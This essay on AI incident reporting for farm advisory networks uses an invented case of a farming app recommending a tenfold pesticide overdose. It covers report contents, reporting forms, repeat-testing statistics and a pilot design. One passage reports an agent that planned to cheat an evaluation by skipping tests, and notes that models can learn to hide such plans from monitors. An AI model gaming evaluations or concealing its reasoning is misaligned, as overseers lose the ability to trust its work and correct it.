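GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) concentrates on the largest developers. It recommends requiring them to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that they have carried out their plans to fix failures. These changes would fill real gaps, but they would help a farmer mainly if the rules on keeping data and checking fixes also applied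 to ordinary complaints.

One objection to wider laws is that they would swamp the bodies that receive reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where automatic monitors produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them. If developers had to report each of their tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents, a small state office could easily overlook an important one.

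Reports from the public could be just as numerous. If 100 million people used chatbots and one in 10,000 of them filed a report each month, there would be 10,000 reports a month. That hypothetical figure is slightly more than NASA's aviation reporting system received per month in 2023, and NASA's analysts are experts reading reports from other trained professionals. Many chatbot complaints would lack usable detail, and some would not involve an error.

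This is a good argument against making everyone report everything, but a weaker one against accepting more voluntary reports. With enough staff, an AI office could, like NASA, read every report quickly and analyse only some in full. It could keep a strict deadline for the most serious events. It could also accept reports in batches from organisations that have already removed duplicates and asked for missing details.

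California could soon provide some evidence on how large the burden is. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary. The summary has to cover only the incidents the office has reviewed, but the office could add how many reports the public sent and how many it left unread.

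## What makes a report of an AI failure usable as evidence

A developer or regulator can act on a report only if it contains enough detail to be checked. In an invented example, a farm-supply company sells a phone app called Farm Assistant, which runs on another company's language model. A grower asks the app how much of an insecticide to spray on sweetcorn. The limit on the label is 3.2 fluid ounces per acre, but the app answers 32. Within a week, an extension agent hears about the mistake from three growers, Hall, Ortiz and Webb.

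The agent could send the seller this report:

> Several growers tell me your app gives dangerous pesticide rates. One of them has lost most of his sweetcorn. Please fix this urgently.

All of this is true, but the seller can do little with it. An engineer cannot find the conversation without knowing the pesticide, the rate or the day. "Several growers" could mean three wrong answers or one wrong answer that three people talked about.

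### A stronger report

Suppose the agent instead visits Hall's farm, looks at the phone and the field, and writes this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Farm Assistant 4.2 on an Android phone; underlying model unknown |
| Date and time | 9 June 2026, 6:40 a.m. Central time, from the phone |
| Exact input | "How much of this per acre for armyworm in sweetcorn?" (first message in a new chat) |
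| Exact output | "Apply 32 fluid ounces per acre." Full chat and screenshot attached |
| Files and settings | Hall attached a photo of the jug; location on, web search off |
| Actions by the system | Copied the rate into the app's spray plan; did not control the sprayer |
| What the user did next | Sprayed 6 acres at 32 fluid ounces per acre on 10 June; spray record attached |
| Harm | Scorched leaves on about 5 acres; Hall estimates a $9,000 loss; nobody ill |
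| How the adviser knows | Read the chat, the label and the spray record and saw the field on 14 June; Hall described the spraying |
| Conversation identifier | Copied from the app; sent privately |

The version matters because the app, the model behind it and the seller's label files can all change separately. The agent can find the version in the app's settings, but should write "unknown" for the model rather than guess. Asking the assistant which model it runs on is unreliable because chatbots sometimes get this wrong.

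The time of a failure helps an engineer find the right record and see whether an update came before or after the failure. The time zone belongs in the report too, since 6:40 a.m. Central time in June is 11:40 a.m. on a server that uses universal time.

A paraphrase of the question would hide a likely source of the mistake. Hall never typed the insecticide's name, which appeared only in the photo of the jug, so the assistant may have misread it. Earlier messages in a chat can also influence an answer, so the agent notes that there were none. The report also needs the whole answer, because a warning to check the label may appear further down the screen.

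The AI's settings can point to other causes of a failure. If web search was on, for example, the wrong rate might have come from a web page. Location also matters because a pesticide's permitted uses can differ between states.

The entry on the system's actions affects what the seller has to fix. The app saved the wrong rate in Hall's spray plan, so if the seller corrected only the app's future answers, the wrong rate would still be in the plan for the next spraying. The entry would matter even more for an AI agent that orders chemicals or sets the sprayer itself, because a person might never see the number.

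What Hall did next connects the answer to the damage. When describing the damage, the agent should separate observations from estimates and record more than the financial loss. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) bases the seriousness of property damage partly on whether the property is still usable and whether the loss affects someone's livelihood. The share of Hall's crop that survived would help answer both questions.

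An adviser also needs to explain how they know each fact, because they were not there when the system failed. The agent saw the chat and the scorched leaves but only heard about the spraying. If Hall later remembers using a lower dose, a reader can tell which parts of the report are still reliable.

### What only the companies' logs can show

The agent cannot see the instructions that the seller's app added to Hall's question, or any label text the app looked up. The model's developer may also have a record of which version of the model answered, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and whether a safety filter reacted. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies log inputs, outputs, version identifiers and settings, along with a dated history of changes to the model and its safeguards.

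For AI agents, the logs may include the model's written reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But the paper cites evidence that models can learn to hide such plans if developers penalise them for writing the plans down. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

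Identifiers connect the adviser's evidence to these logs. A conversation identifier is a code for one chat, and a request identifier is a code for one question and its answer. The agent copies the conversation identifier from Hall's app and sends it to the seller. The seller uses it to find the 6:40 question and the request identifier that the developer's system returned. The seller then passes the request identifier to the developer, whose engineer can open the right record without searching everybody's chats.

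If an app does not show users an identifier, the account's email address, the exact time and the first words of the question may be enough. Hall should not delete the chat or the app, since this could also delete the seller's copy.

The agent should report quickly, because companies do not keep every log indefinitely. Evidence about the lead-up to a serious incident is often lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident, according to act legal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this does not help if nobody realises in time that an ordinary chat was part of one.

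### What the published forms leave out

Several organisations have proposed standard contents for AI incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's version in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 filled gaps.

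Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the product's name and version, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. The agent's weak report would therefore qualify with little more than a title, an attachment and a few ticked boxes added, but an engineer still could not use it to find Hall's chat. Perset and colleagues allow other systems that use the framework to make more criteria mandatory.

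In their brief for CSET, Dixon and Frase group the contents of an incident report into nine components. They cover severity in detail, including how long the harm lasts, how many people it could reach and whether it can be remedied. Their technical information comes from standard documents about the system, the model and its data. These documents describe a model in general and would not show what it did in a particular incident. Dixon and Frase suggest that members of the public use a shorter form covering the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

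The EU has two forms, both mainly for companies. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has spaces for serial, batch and firmware numbers, like a form for a faulty machine. A company could name the agent in the "initial reporter" section, but the form has no separate field for the exact question and answer.

The form for general-purpose models covers nine items, according to act legal. Developers give seven of them in the first report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the available evidence. They give the model's inputs and outputs later, in a root cause analysis. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU code also agree to let users and third parties report incidents to them through clear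 channels. An adviser could use such a channel.

Sidhu and colleagues published their own template in July 2026. It lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and has them describe what the system did without explaining why. Suspected causes go in a separate section, where "unknown" is one of the choices. But the template requires the model's name and version without offering "unknown" for either, so a grower who uses someone else's app would have to leave them blank or guess.

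| Form | Who fills it in | Product or model version | Exact question and answer | Follow-up reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Anyone | Optional | No separate field; can go in the supporting material | Not built in |
| Dixon and Frase | Mainly organisations; shorter form for the public | In technical documents | No separate field | Investigation can add details |
| EU, high-risk (draft) | Developers and deployers | Yes | No separate field | Initial, follow-up and final |
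| EU, general-purpose | Developers of the most powerful models | Names the model involved | Added in the root-cause analysis | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Developers, deployers, users and others | Required | Described in words | Initial, follow-up and final |

These forms ask for much that an adviser cannot know and mostly lack a place for the most useful thing an adviser can supply, the exact exchange. A first report from an advisory network could be much shorter:

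1. Which product was it, and which version if you know?
2. When did it happen?
3. What exactly did the user enter, and what exactly came back? Attach the original if possible.
4. What happened next, and what harm did it cause or nearly cause?
5. How do you know?
6. Could this hurt somebody else soon?
7. Whom can we contact, and what may we share?

"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to any of these except the product and what it did. The receiving body then gives the report a reference number, which the agent quotes in every follow-up. In the example, the agent sends the first report on 14 June because other growers may be about to spray. Follow-ups can add the reports from Ortiz and Webb, the results of repeating the question and a better estimate of the loss. Under the draft EU guidance, developers should likewise send an incomplete first report when necessary to meet the deadline.

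Follow-up reports need clearly defined dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" on the EU form could mean the day the system was working again or the day the harm stopped. If the seller corrects the app on 20 June but Hall cannot sell the corn in August, the two dates are weeks apart.

### Five checks before passing a report on

The five questions that plant clinics put to a diagnosis also work for an AI failure, with some changes:

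1. **Does the report describe a particular failure?** "Dangerous pesticide rates" does not. "32 instead of 3.2 fluid ounces per acre" does. If one report mixes a wrong dose with an invented citation, the checker should split it.
2. **How specific is it?** It may identify only "a chatbot", or a product, or a product with its version and exact answer. The checker records the level and keeps all three.
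3. **Could this product have done this?** If Farm Assistant had no feature for pesticides, the checker would follow up. The seller might have added one last week.
4. **Does the evidence support the description?** The screenshot and the label support Hall's report. If Hall only remembered the number, the checker would accept the report and note the weaker evidence.
5. **Could something else explain it?** The answer might have given the amount for ten acres, or the amount of diluted spray. The checker flags such a report but keeps it.

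The agent's weak report fails the first check, but the checker should phone the agent before rejecting it. Checkers of AI reports also have an advantage over plant clinic checkers because they can ask the app the same question again.

### Repeating the question

If the agent puts Hall's question to Farm Assistant 30 more times, with the same photo and settings, and gets 3.2 every time, that does not show that Hall invented the answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so a rare mistake can easily fail to appear in 30 attempts.

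If the assistant gives the wrong dose with probability p each time, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 repeats with no failures, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, close to the approximate 3/30 = 10%. So the agent can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. If 10,000 growers asked the same question, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 1,000 wrong doses.

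An agent learns very little about the failure rate by repeating a question a few times. If three answers show no failure, the rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 answers without a failure, so the seller should do that testing.

The calculation assumes that the repeats are independent and that the conditions stay the same. The agent should start a new chat each time and turn off any memory feature, because an earlier correct answer could influence the next one. The agent can also try changing the wording or leaving out the photo, but should count those results separately. If the photo caused the mistake, 300 correct answers to a typed question would not show how often the mistake happens.

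Suppose the wrong dose appears in four of the 30 repeats. The best estimate of the failure rate is 13%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. The seller then announces a fix, and another 30 repeats produce no errors. If the fix had no effect, the chance of seeing no errors would be only about 1% at a failure rate of 13%, but 29% if the rate had been 4% all along. The fix has probably helped, but the agent cannot be sure.

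The seller may have updated the app after Hall used it on 9 June, so a test on 14 June may not be of the same version. The agent should note the date and version of every test. The companies may be the only ones able to run the old version again, and they can do so only if they have kept the model, instructions and label files that went with it.

Repeating the test helps estimate how often a failure happens, but it cannot prove that the failure never happened. If the seller's log contains Hall's question and the answer "32", that establishes the event even if nobody sees that answer again. If the product can take actions, such as ordering chemicals, anyone repeating the test should use an account that cannot cause real effects.

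### Finding the fault

Hall's overdose could have several causes, which need different repairs:

| Type of fault | What it would mean here | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model received the correct label text and still wrote 32 | The seller's record of what it sent to the model |
| Product error | The seller's label file had lost the decimal point | The file, and a correct answer once the seller repairs it |
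| User error | Hall photographed a different product or misread the answer | The photo and the exact answer |
| Missing safeguard | The app had the correct limit but did not compare the answer with it | The app's design, and tests with other excessive doses |

More than one of these can apply. A simple program could have compared 32 with the limit of 3.2 and blocked the answer, whatever caused the error. If the seller fixes only the label file, another mistake could reach a grower in the same way. Dixon and Frase recommend recording technical causes separately from human and organisational ones, to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm and to learn more about how people and AI systems interact.

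Someone may also have caused the failure deliberately, for example by tampering with the label file. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* lists six ways AI causes harm, including misuse and cyberattacks as well as unintentional failures.

Under the draft EU guidance, an AI failure caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This test is useful here, although the guidance's rules for high-risk systems would not cover Farm Assistant. In Hall's case, the test requires two causal links. The app's answer must have led to the overdose, which would be doubtful if Hall had written 32 in the spray plan before opening the app. The overdose must also have scorched the leaves, which would be doubtful if an unsprayed strip of the same field looked just as bad.

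The guidance limits this test to intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes unexpected errors by users. Hall should have read the label, but a company that sells quick answers to farmers can expect that some won't read it. The case would be different if Hall had sprayed after seeing a warning that 32 exceeded the legal limit.

The OECD form could blur this distinction because it puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" in one category. A grower who trusted the app too much would be grouped with someone who abused it deliberately. The agent can avoid this problem by describing what Hall did and letting the receiving body choose the category. Similarly, a report that begins "the AI hallucinated" may lead engineers to examine the model when the fault is in a label file.

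### Duplicates and false reports

The agent then speaks to the other two growers. Ortiz asked the app on 11 June and also got 32. While preparing to spray, Ortiz noticed that a one-gallon jug would cover only four acres, read the label and stopped. Webb never asked the app and had only received Hall's screenshot in a group chat. The three growers therefore describe two events, an incident and a near miss.

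Reports with matching text are not always duplicates. Hall and Ortiz received the same answer in different conversations, so their reports should stay separate but be linked to the shared fault. Webb's screenshot shows the same conversation as Hall's and belongs in Hall's record. It still has some value as evidence that Hall had the screenshot before the agent became involved.

Several organisations may also receive reports of the same event. Wei and Heim describe a large American network for reporting harm from pesticides, which includes poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and the EPA. If one of Hall's workers had fallen ill, a hospital might have reported the insecticide without knowing about the app. The agent should ask where else people have reported the event and quote those reference numbers, so that the reports can support each other without being counted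 as separate events.

Some reports will be false. Anyone can edit the words on a web page before taking a screenshot, or tell a chatbot to reply with "32 fluid ounces" and crop out the instruction. A rival company or somebody seeking compensation might have reason to do this. Viewing the full chat on the grower's phone makes such tricks harder, and the company can settle most doubts by looking up the identifier. If the company says it has no matching record, it should explain how long it keeps its logs.

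A report written with AI can still be accurate. Hall might ask a chatbot to turn rough notes into a clear complaint, perhaps because English is Hall's second language. But the chatbot may add a plausible version number or a symptom that Hall never mentioned, so the agent should ask whether AI helped write the report, keep the rough notes and check each fact with Hall. AI also makes it easy to send hundreds of differently worded complaints about events that never happened. A report from an adviser who has met the grower and seen the phone would be much harder to produce in bulk.

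### Consent and private information

Besides the question about insecticide, Hall's chat may mention debts, a worker's illness or the location of the farm, and a photo file may include the place where Hall took it. The agent should send only the relevant messages, along with any earlier ones that could have influenced the answer. The agent should make any removals on a copy and note what is missing.

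Consent should cover each recipient separately. Hall may be willing to send the full chat to the seller but want only a summary in a public database. Hall should also know that the seller can use a conversation identifier to find the account, so a report that includes one is not anonymous to the seller even if it omits Hall's name. Any public version should therefore leave the identifier out.

Hall also has reason to be careful because spraying more of a pesticide than the label allows is illegal in the United States, so a report that describes the overdose is evidence against Hall. The agent should explain this before sending anything to a regulator, and should not promise secrecy without knowing whether the agent's employer or state law requires a report. If Hall refuses consent, the agent can still test the app, report the results and warn other growers without mentioning Hall.

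Removing names does not always protect people. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had made less identifiable. They recommend collecting only what an investigation needs, but acknowledge that this can leave too little detail to trace a failure. An advisory network could reduce this conflict between privacy and traceability by keeping the full record and sending each recipient only the parts it needs.

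### What each use requires

To repair a label file, the seller and the model's developer need the exchange, the identifiers and the results of the repeats, but not Hall's name or photographs of the field. The agent should ask them to save the old version before they change anything. Under the draft EU guidance, developers of high-risk systems must similarly tell the authorities before making changes that could affect an investigation, such as overwriting data or altering logs.

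A regulator looking for a pattern needs reports it can compare. If one agent writes "ten times too high" and another writes "32 fl oz", a search may miss the connection. Both should enter the stated dose, the label limit and the units in separate boxes. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The regulator also needs to know that Hall, Ortiz and Webb account for two events, and it needs a rough count from the seller of how many people ask the app about doses.

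A claim for compensation requires the most evidence, because the seller could challenge every step from the app's answer to the scorched leaves. Hall should keep the phone, the original chat, the jug, the receipts and the spray record. An independent laboratory could test leaves for the insecticide if somebody has sealed and dated the samples.

Hall also needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who received each item of evidence, when they received it and what they did with it. For the exported chat, the agent can leave the original file untouched, work from a copy and calculate a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the file. A matching hash later shows that the file has not changed since 14 June, but not that it was genuine then, so the companies' logs remain important. Hall or a lawyer should write to both companies early asking them to preserve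 those logs.

Even with an official incident report, Hall would need the underlying evidence to prove the claim. The Commission's draft form states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the incident.

On 14 June the agent may not know whether Hall will make a claim. By the time Hall decides, the jug and the chat may be gone, so the agent should help save the originals whenever somebody has been hurt or lost a significant amount of money. For a near miss like Ortiz's, a copy of the chat and its identifier is usually enough.

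## Whether advisory networks could do this work

To document failures as carefully as in Hall's case, an extension agent needs time, training and someone to send the evidence to. Some advisory networks already have parts of a reporting system, because they run their own AI tools and ask experts to correct the answers. These corrections contain much of the information a failure report needs, so it matters who receives them.

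### Networks that correct their own AI tools

American extension services have a chatbot called ExtensionBot, which finds its answers in extension publications and cites them. The Extension Foundation, a non-profit that supports these services, has developed it since 2019. The foundation's publication *ExtensionBot* reports over 60,000 conversations between May 2024 and April 2025 on a budget of at most $180,000 a year, or about $3 per conversation.

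ExtensionBot users can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Oregon State University Extension's *ExtensionBot Demo*. Extension Foundation (2025) later announced a version with "improved feedback tools" and a choice of AI models. The foundation did not explain who reads the feedback or whether any of it goes to the models' developers. The choice of models could help locate a fault. If every model gives the same wrong answer from the same publication, the publication is probably wrong, and the extension service that wrote it can correct it without contacting a developer.

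Digital Green, a non-profit that works with small farmers, has a more elaborate process for reviewing answers from its chatbot, FarmerChat. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how agricultural experts score an answer for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, mark what is wrong and write a better version. Two experts independently score a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles disagreements. Experts have reviewed more than 25,000 questions and answers from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria.

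Digital Green breaks the corrected answers into single facts, such as one fertiliser dose and its timing, and trains models on them. This training raised the share of expert-approved facts that GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, included in its answers from 26.2% to 50.3%. Expert corrections can therefore greatly improve a product, although the retrained model still missed about half of the facts.

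These corrections are not failure reports. Digital Green has published a set of verified questions and answers that anyone, including OpenAI, could use. But a good answer doesn't show which version of the product gave a bad one, or what happened to the crop. Reviewers also exclude answers that recommend banned pesticides or leave out required safety instructions. Excluding these answers makes sense for training data, but they are the ones a developer or regulator would most need to hear about.

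*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an app in Ghana that uses AI to draft advice on pests and sends each draft to a local extension officer to check before the farmer gets it. During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 drafts and made substantive changes to 19. In 16 of those, they changed the advice on which pesticide to use or how much. Some of these changes added useful information, such as the brand names that local shops sell, rather than correcting an error. If an advisory network reported every edit to the developer as a failure, it would wrongly include these additions.

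The Ghanaian app stores approved advice and reuses it for similar cases. It also uses the officers' changes to improve its instructions to the model. As a result, a single correction or missed error can affect many farmers. In a simulation with 1,240 cases, the app answered 60% from its store of approved advice.

FarmerChat and the Ghanaian app both use OpenAI models, but the experts' corrections mainly improve those two products. A farmer who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question may still get the wrong dose. To help that farmer, someone would have to report the correction to the chatbot's developer.

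### An implausible usage figure

Calculating a failure rate from a count of corrections requires knowing how often people use the tool, and one published usage total for FarmerChat is almost certainly wrong. Davis and colleagues write that it reached over 165,000 farmers and answered over 200 million queries between April 2024 and March 2025. That would mean an average of more than three questions per farmer every day for a year. *Farmer.Chat* (2024), an early paper on the system, and Digital Green's *FarmerChat*, an undated product page, give much lower figures.

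| Source | Users | Queries | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farmer.Chat* | Over 15,000 | Over 300,000 | About 20 |
| Davis and colleagues | Over 165,000 | Over 200 million | About 1,200 |
| Digital Green | Over 830,000 | Over 6.2 million | About 7 |

The correct total for that year may have been 2 million, or 12 queries per farmer, but this is only a guess. If so, a thousand confirmed failures would mean a failure rate of one in 2,000 queries, rather than the one in 200,000 calculated from the published total.

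### Staff, money and time

A network that runs a chatbot may not have staff to handle failure reports. The *2026 Extension Foundation National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American extension and agricultural research staff in mid-2025. Of those who answered, 94% reported no new leadership posts for AI at their institutions, and 91% reported no new staff or faculty roles. About half were unsure where their institution's AI policies were heading. Only 47 people in 29 states took part, and two-thirds were leaders, so these percentages are rough.

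Extension staff who met at a conference in February 2026 were less optimistic about AI than their leaders. They described a "productivity paradox", in which the time they saved with AI went into checking its output. Many saw AI as one more duty in an already full job. Reporting failures would add to this load, although an extension agent who has just checked an AI answer has already done part of the work of reporting it.

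Participants in SeedAI's workshop described the same shortage in other networks. They said that extension agents and small-business counsellors need AI training themselves before they can support others, but lack the capacity for both. The participants recommended funding more capacity in existing networks instead of building new ones.

In poorer countries each adviser often has far more clients. Davis and colleagues give a recommended ratio of one extension worker to 500 farmers, but in many countries the actual ratio is closer to one to 5,000. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, which covers five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) found that even the published material behind the services' answers took a lot of labour to check and keep up to date.

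AI could make the shortage of field staff worse. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* puts the yearly cost of in-person advice at up to 3,300 rupees per farmer, compared with 33 rupees for FarmerChat. A government that cut field staff because of these figures would lose the people best placed to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

How long a report would take has to be estimated from similar work. Extension Foundation's *Subject Matter Expert Reviewers Needed* offered pest specialists $1,000 to review about 100 test questions for ExtensionBot, in an estimated 8 to 12 hours. This works out at five to seven minutes and $10 per question. But the specialists only had to judge whether the questions were realistic, whereas an adviser also has to talk to a client and check an answer. A rough guess for a simple case is 50 minutes:

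| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Ask the client what happened and read the chat | 10 |
| Save the exchange, date, product and version | 5 |
| Check the answer against a label or another source | 10 |
| Explain consent and remove private details | 10 |
| Write the report | 10 |
| Tell the client later what came of it | 5 |

A farm visit might add three hours. If 500 advisers each sent two reports a year, and one report in ten needed a visit, they would spend about 1,130 hours on reports in total, or a little over two hours per adviser. Central staff might need another half hour per report to check it, look for duplicates and contact the developer. At $100 an hour, which is roughly what the pest specialists earned, the total would be about $163,000 a year. That is slightly less than ExtensionBot's maximum budget, but this estimate leaves out training, software and complaints that turn out not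 to be failures.

The burden would be heavier where advisers have more clients. The Ghanaian officers who tested the app served nearly 1,500 farmers each on average. If one farmer in 100 had a failure worth reporting in a season, an officer would have 15 reports to write, which would take more than 12 hours even without farm visits.

### What advisers would add

Developers may be able to find many failures more cheaply with automatic monitors, but monitors miss a lot. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

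The 38.3% figure is not an estimate of how much harmful farming advice people would catch. The people in the study included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 14.5% involved bad output or a faulty content filter. The rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services. The study also covers only incidents that a person or a monitor detected, so it would omit a wrong pesticide dose that nobody noticed.

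The reason monitors miss bad answers does apply to farms. A monitor can easily detect that a request has failed, but an answer that arrives on time and reads well looks like a success. Chen and colleagues note that users often found the bad outputs. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers may learn of some widely spread harms only if the people affected report them.

Human reports at Microsoft had a lower false-alarm rate than alerts from monitors (6.6% against 11.0%), but engineers took longer to resolve them. Engineers also passed 14.3% of the human-reported incidents to a different team, compared with about 9% of those from monitors. One reason is that an automatic alert usually identifies the failing service, while a person may only describe a symptom. An adviser who supplies the product's version and a conversation identifier would reduce that delay.

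Automatic checks can also assess the content of an answer. Li and colleagues had a larger AI model review the 135 Ghanaian drafts. It flagged 16 of the 19 that officers had substantially changed, and only two of the others. A developer could run such a check on every answer, which no adviser could do. Advisers are therefore hard to justify if their only job is to spot doses that contradict an official list.

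Advisers would contribute more in cases that a developer's own checks are likely to miss. Digital Green, for example, prioritizes common questions, unfamiliar topics, low-confidence answers and previously flagged answers when checking answers. These checks could miss a confident wrong answer to a rare question about a familiar crop. Digital Green also searches users' combined queries for signs of pest outbreaks and misinformation, according to IndiaAI's *FarmerChat*, an Indian government page. An agent who visits the farm can find out whether the crop recovered.

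A client can report a failure directly, which is quicker and cheaper when the mistake is obvious. An adviser is more useful when the client has lost money, doesn't know which product gave the answer, or hasn't realised that AI was involved. The adviser may also have heard of the same mistake from another client.

### How many reports make a pattern

Analysts of drug reactions often require at least three cases before they treat a pattern as a signal. Suppose that a chatbot's mistake harms 20 farmers and that each case has the same, independent chance p of reaching the same office. The chance that the office receives at least three reports is one minus the chances of receiving none, exactly one or exactly two:

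1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

The number 190 is the number of ways to choose two cases out of 20.

| Share of failures reported | Average number of reports | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 79% |

The shares of one in 25 and one in five come from estimates for dicamba and serve only as an illustration. The share of AI failures reported could be higher or lower, and advisers might not raise it by nearly that much. But if they did raise it from one in 25 to one in five, the office would have a 79% chance of receiving three reports after 20 farmers had suffered the failure, instead of after about 105.

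The office must also pool its reports with those from other places. If the 20 failures are spread evenly over five states that do not share reports, and people report one in five, the chance that at least one state receives three or more reports is only about 13%.

The reports may not be independent. If one county in five has an agent who reports every failure and agents in the rest report none, the average reporting rate is still one in five. But if all 20 failures happen in one county, the chance of at least three reports is 20% instead of 79%, because it depends entirely on whether that county's agent reports failures. A network in which a few agents report everything would therefore be less reliable than one in which every agent reports some of the time, even if both send the same number of reports.

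### Reasons the channel might fail

Advisers may believe a wrong answer themselves. Li and colleagues treated a draft as correct if the officer accepted it, so their study cannot show how many errors the officers missed. Advisers are probably most reliable on questions with a definite answer. Digital Green's reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on choices such as organic versus chemical methods. A new channel could start with doses, legal limits and filing deadlines, which an adviser can look up.

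A harder problem is that advisers or their employers may depend on the companies they would report. The Extension Foundation, the University of Illinois and Bayer's crop division belong to a consortium that tests farm AI tools. This does not show that Bayer influences ExtensionBot, but if the chatbot made an error that favoured a Bayer herbicide, the foundation would have to report a problem that embarrassed both itself and a partner. Weed scientists who spoke out about dicamba faced pressure from its manufacturer even without such a tie. Davis and colleagues warn that farm advice in some countries is linked to the sale of supplies, so an adviser may earn money from the product a chatbot recommended.

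Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes a close partnership with OpenAI. It also announces plans for an AI agent that could compare prices and help farmers buy supplies, so a wrong recommendation could lead to a purchase before any adviser had seen it. The partnership does help with reporting, since Digital Green presumably has contacts at OpenAI that a county agent lacks. To limit the conflict of interest, a network could send every report about its own or a partner's product to an outside reviewer at the same time, so that managers couldn't stop an awkward report without anyone noticing.

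Many networks also have the job of promoting AI, as Frazier's proposed AI Extension would. They could still report its failures, since extension services have long advised farmers on herbicides and have also counted the damage from one of them, dicamba. The two roles conflict seriously if a funder judges advisers by how many clients adopt AI, because each failure report then makes the advisers' work look worse. Funders could avoid this by also giving credit for useful reports.

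Clients might stop confiding in an adviser who reports their mistakes. The available evidence on trust is only indirect. In Ghana, 36 farmers who had used the app strongly agreed, on the whole, that an officer's check made them trust its advice more, but they were judging help they had received, not a report of their own mistakes. An adviser can reduce the risk by asking for consent before each report and by helping with the problem even if the client refuses.

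Advisers will also lose interest if nobody answers them. A network cannot force a developer to reply, but it can reply itself. If an AI tool recommended the same wrong dose to three growers, central staff could warn every office within a day and let the agent who sent the first report know they had done so. This would make the report worthwhile even if the developer never responded. When a network controls the tool, its staff can also correct the answer themselves and show the adviser the result.

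### A pilot

An experiment could measure most of these effects. A network could choose 40 similar local offices and assign 20 of them at random to a reporting programme. Advisers in those offices would receive training, a short form and a central contact. In the other 20, advisers would only tell clients how they could report a failure to the developer themselves. The network should assign whole offices rather than individual advisers, because advisers in the same office would soon share the form with each other.

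Suppose each office has 500 clients who use AI, and one in 50 of them notices a harmful failure during the year. Clients in each group of offices would then notice about 200 failures. If one in 25 were reported at the ordinary offices and one in five at the programme offices, the totals would be about eight and 40 reports, a difference that would be hard to miss. If the programme raised the share only to one in 15, its offices would produce about 13 reports, and the pilot would be too small to distinguish this increase from chance.

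The researchers would also need a count of failures that does not depend on reports. They could survey 2,000 randomly chosen clients in each group, which on the same assumptions would find about 40 failures per group, enough to estimate the number of failures to within roughly a third. A survey misses errors that clients never noticed, so experts should also check a sample of chats from clients who agree to share them. The researchers should contact clients again after about a month, because in a 2025 study that Digital Green cites, 70% of farmers had applied FarmerChat's advice within 30 days.

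Researchers could test the advisers by posing as clients and bringing them prepared chats, some with a known error and some without. The advisers would agree to this in advance but would not know which clients were real. The results would show how often advisers catch an error and how often they object to a correct answer.

The pilot could also test the effect of replies. Ten of the programme offices, chosen at random, would get a substantive answer to each report within two weeks, and the other ten would get only an acknowledgement. In both groups, researchers would record the advisers' time, ask clients whether they would bring another problem to the office, and count how many clients did. The pilot should last at least a year, because the effect of training can weaken within months, as it did among doctors in Portugal.

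At least one developer would have to look up each report in its logs. It could then say whether it already knew of the failure, whether the report added anything (as air traffic staff's reports sometimes do for known bird strikes), and what the developer changed as a result. People with no stake in the network or the developer should analyse the results and publish them whatever the outcome. Reports of urgent dangers should go to every office and the developer at once, even if this makes the comparison less clear.

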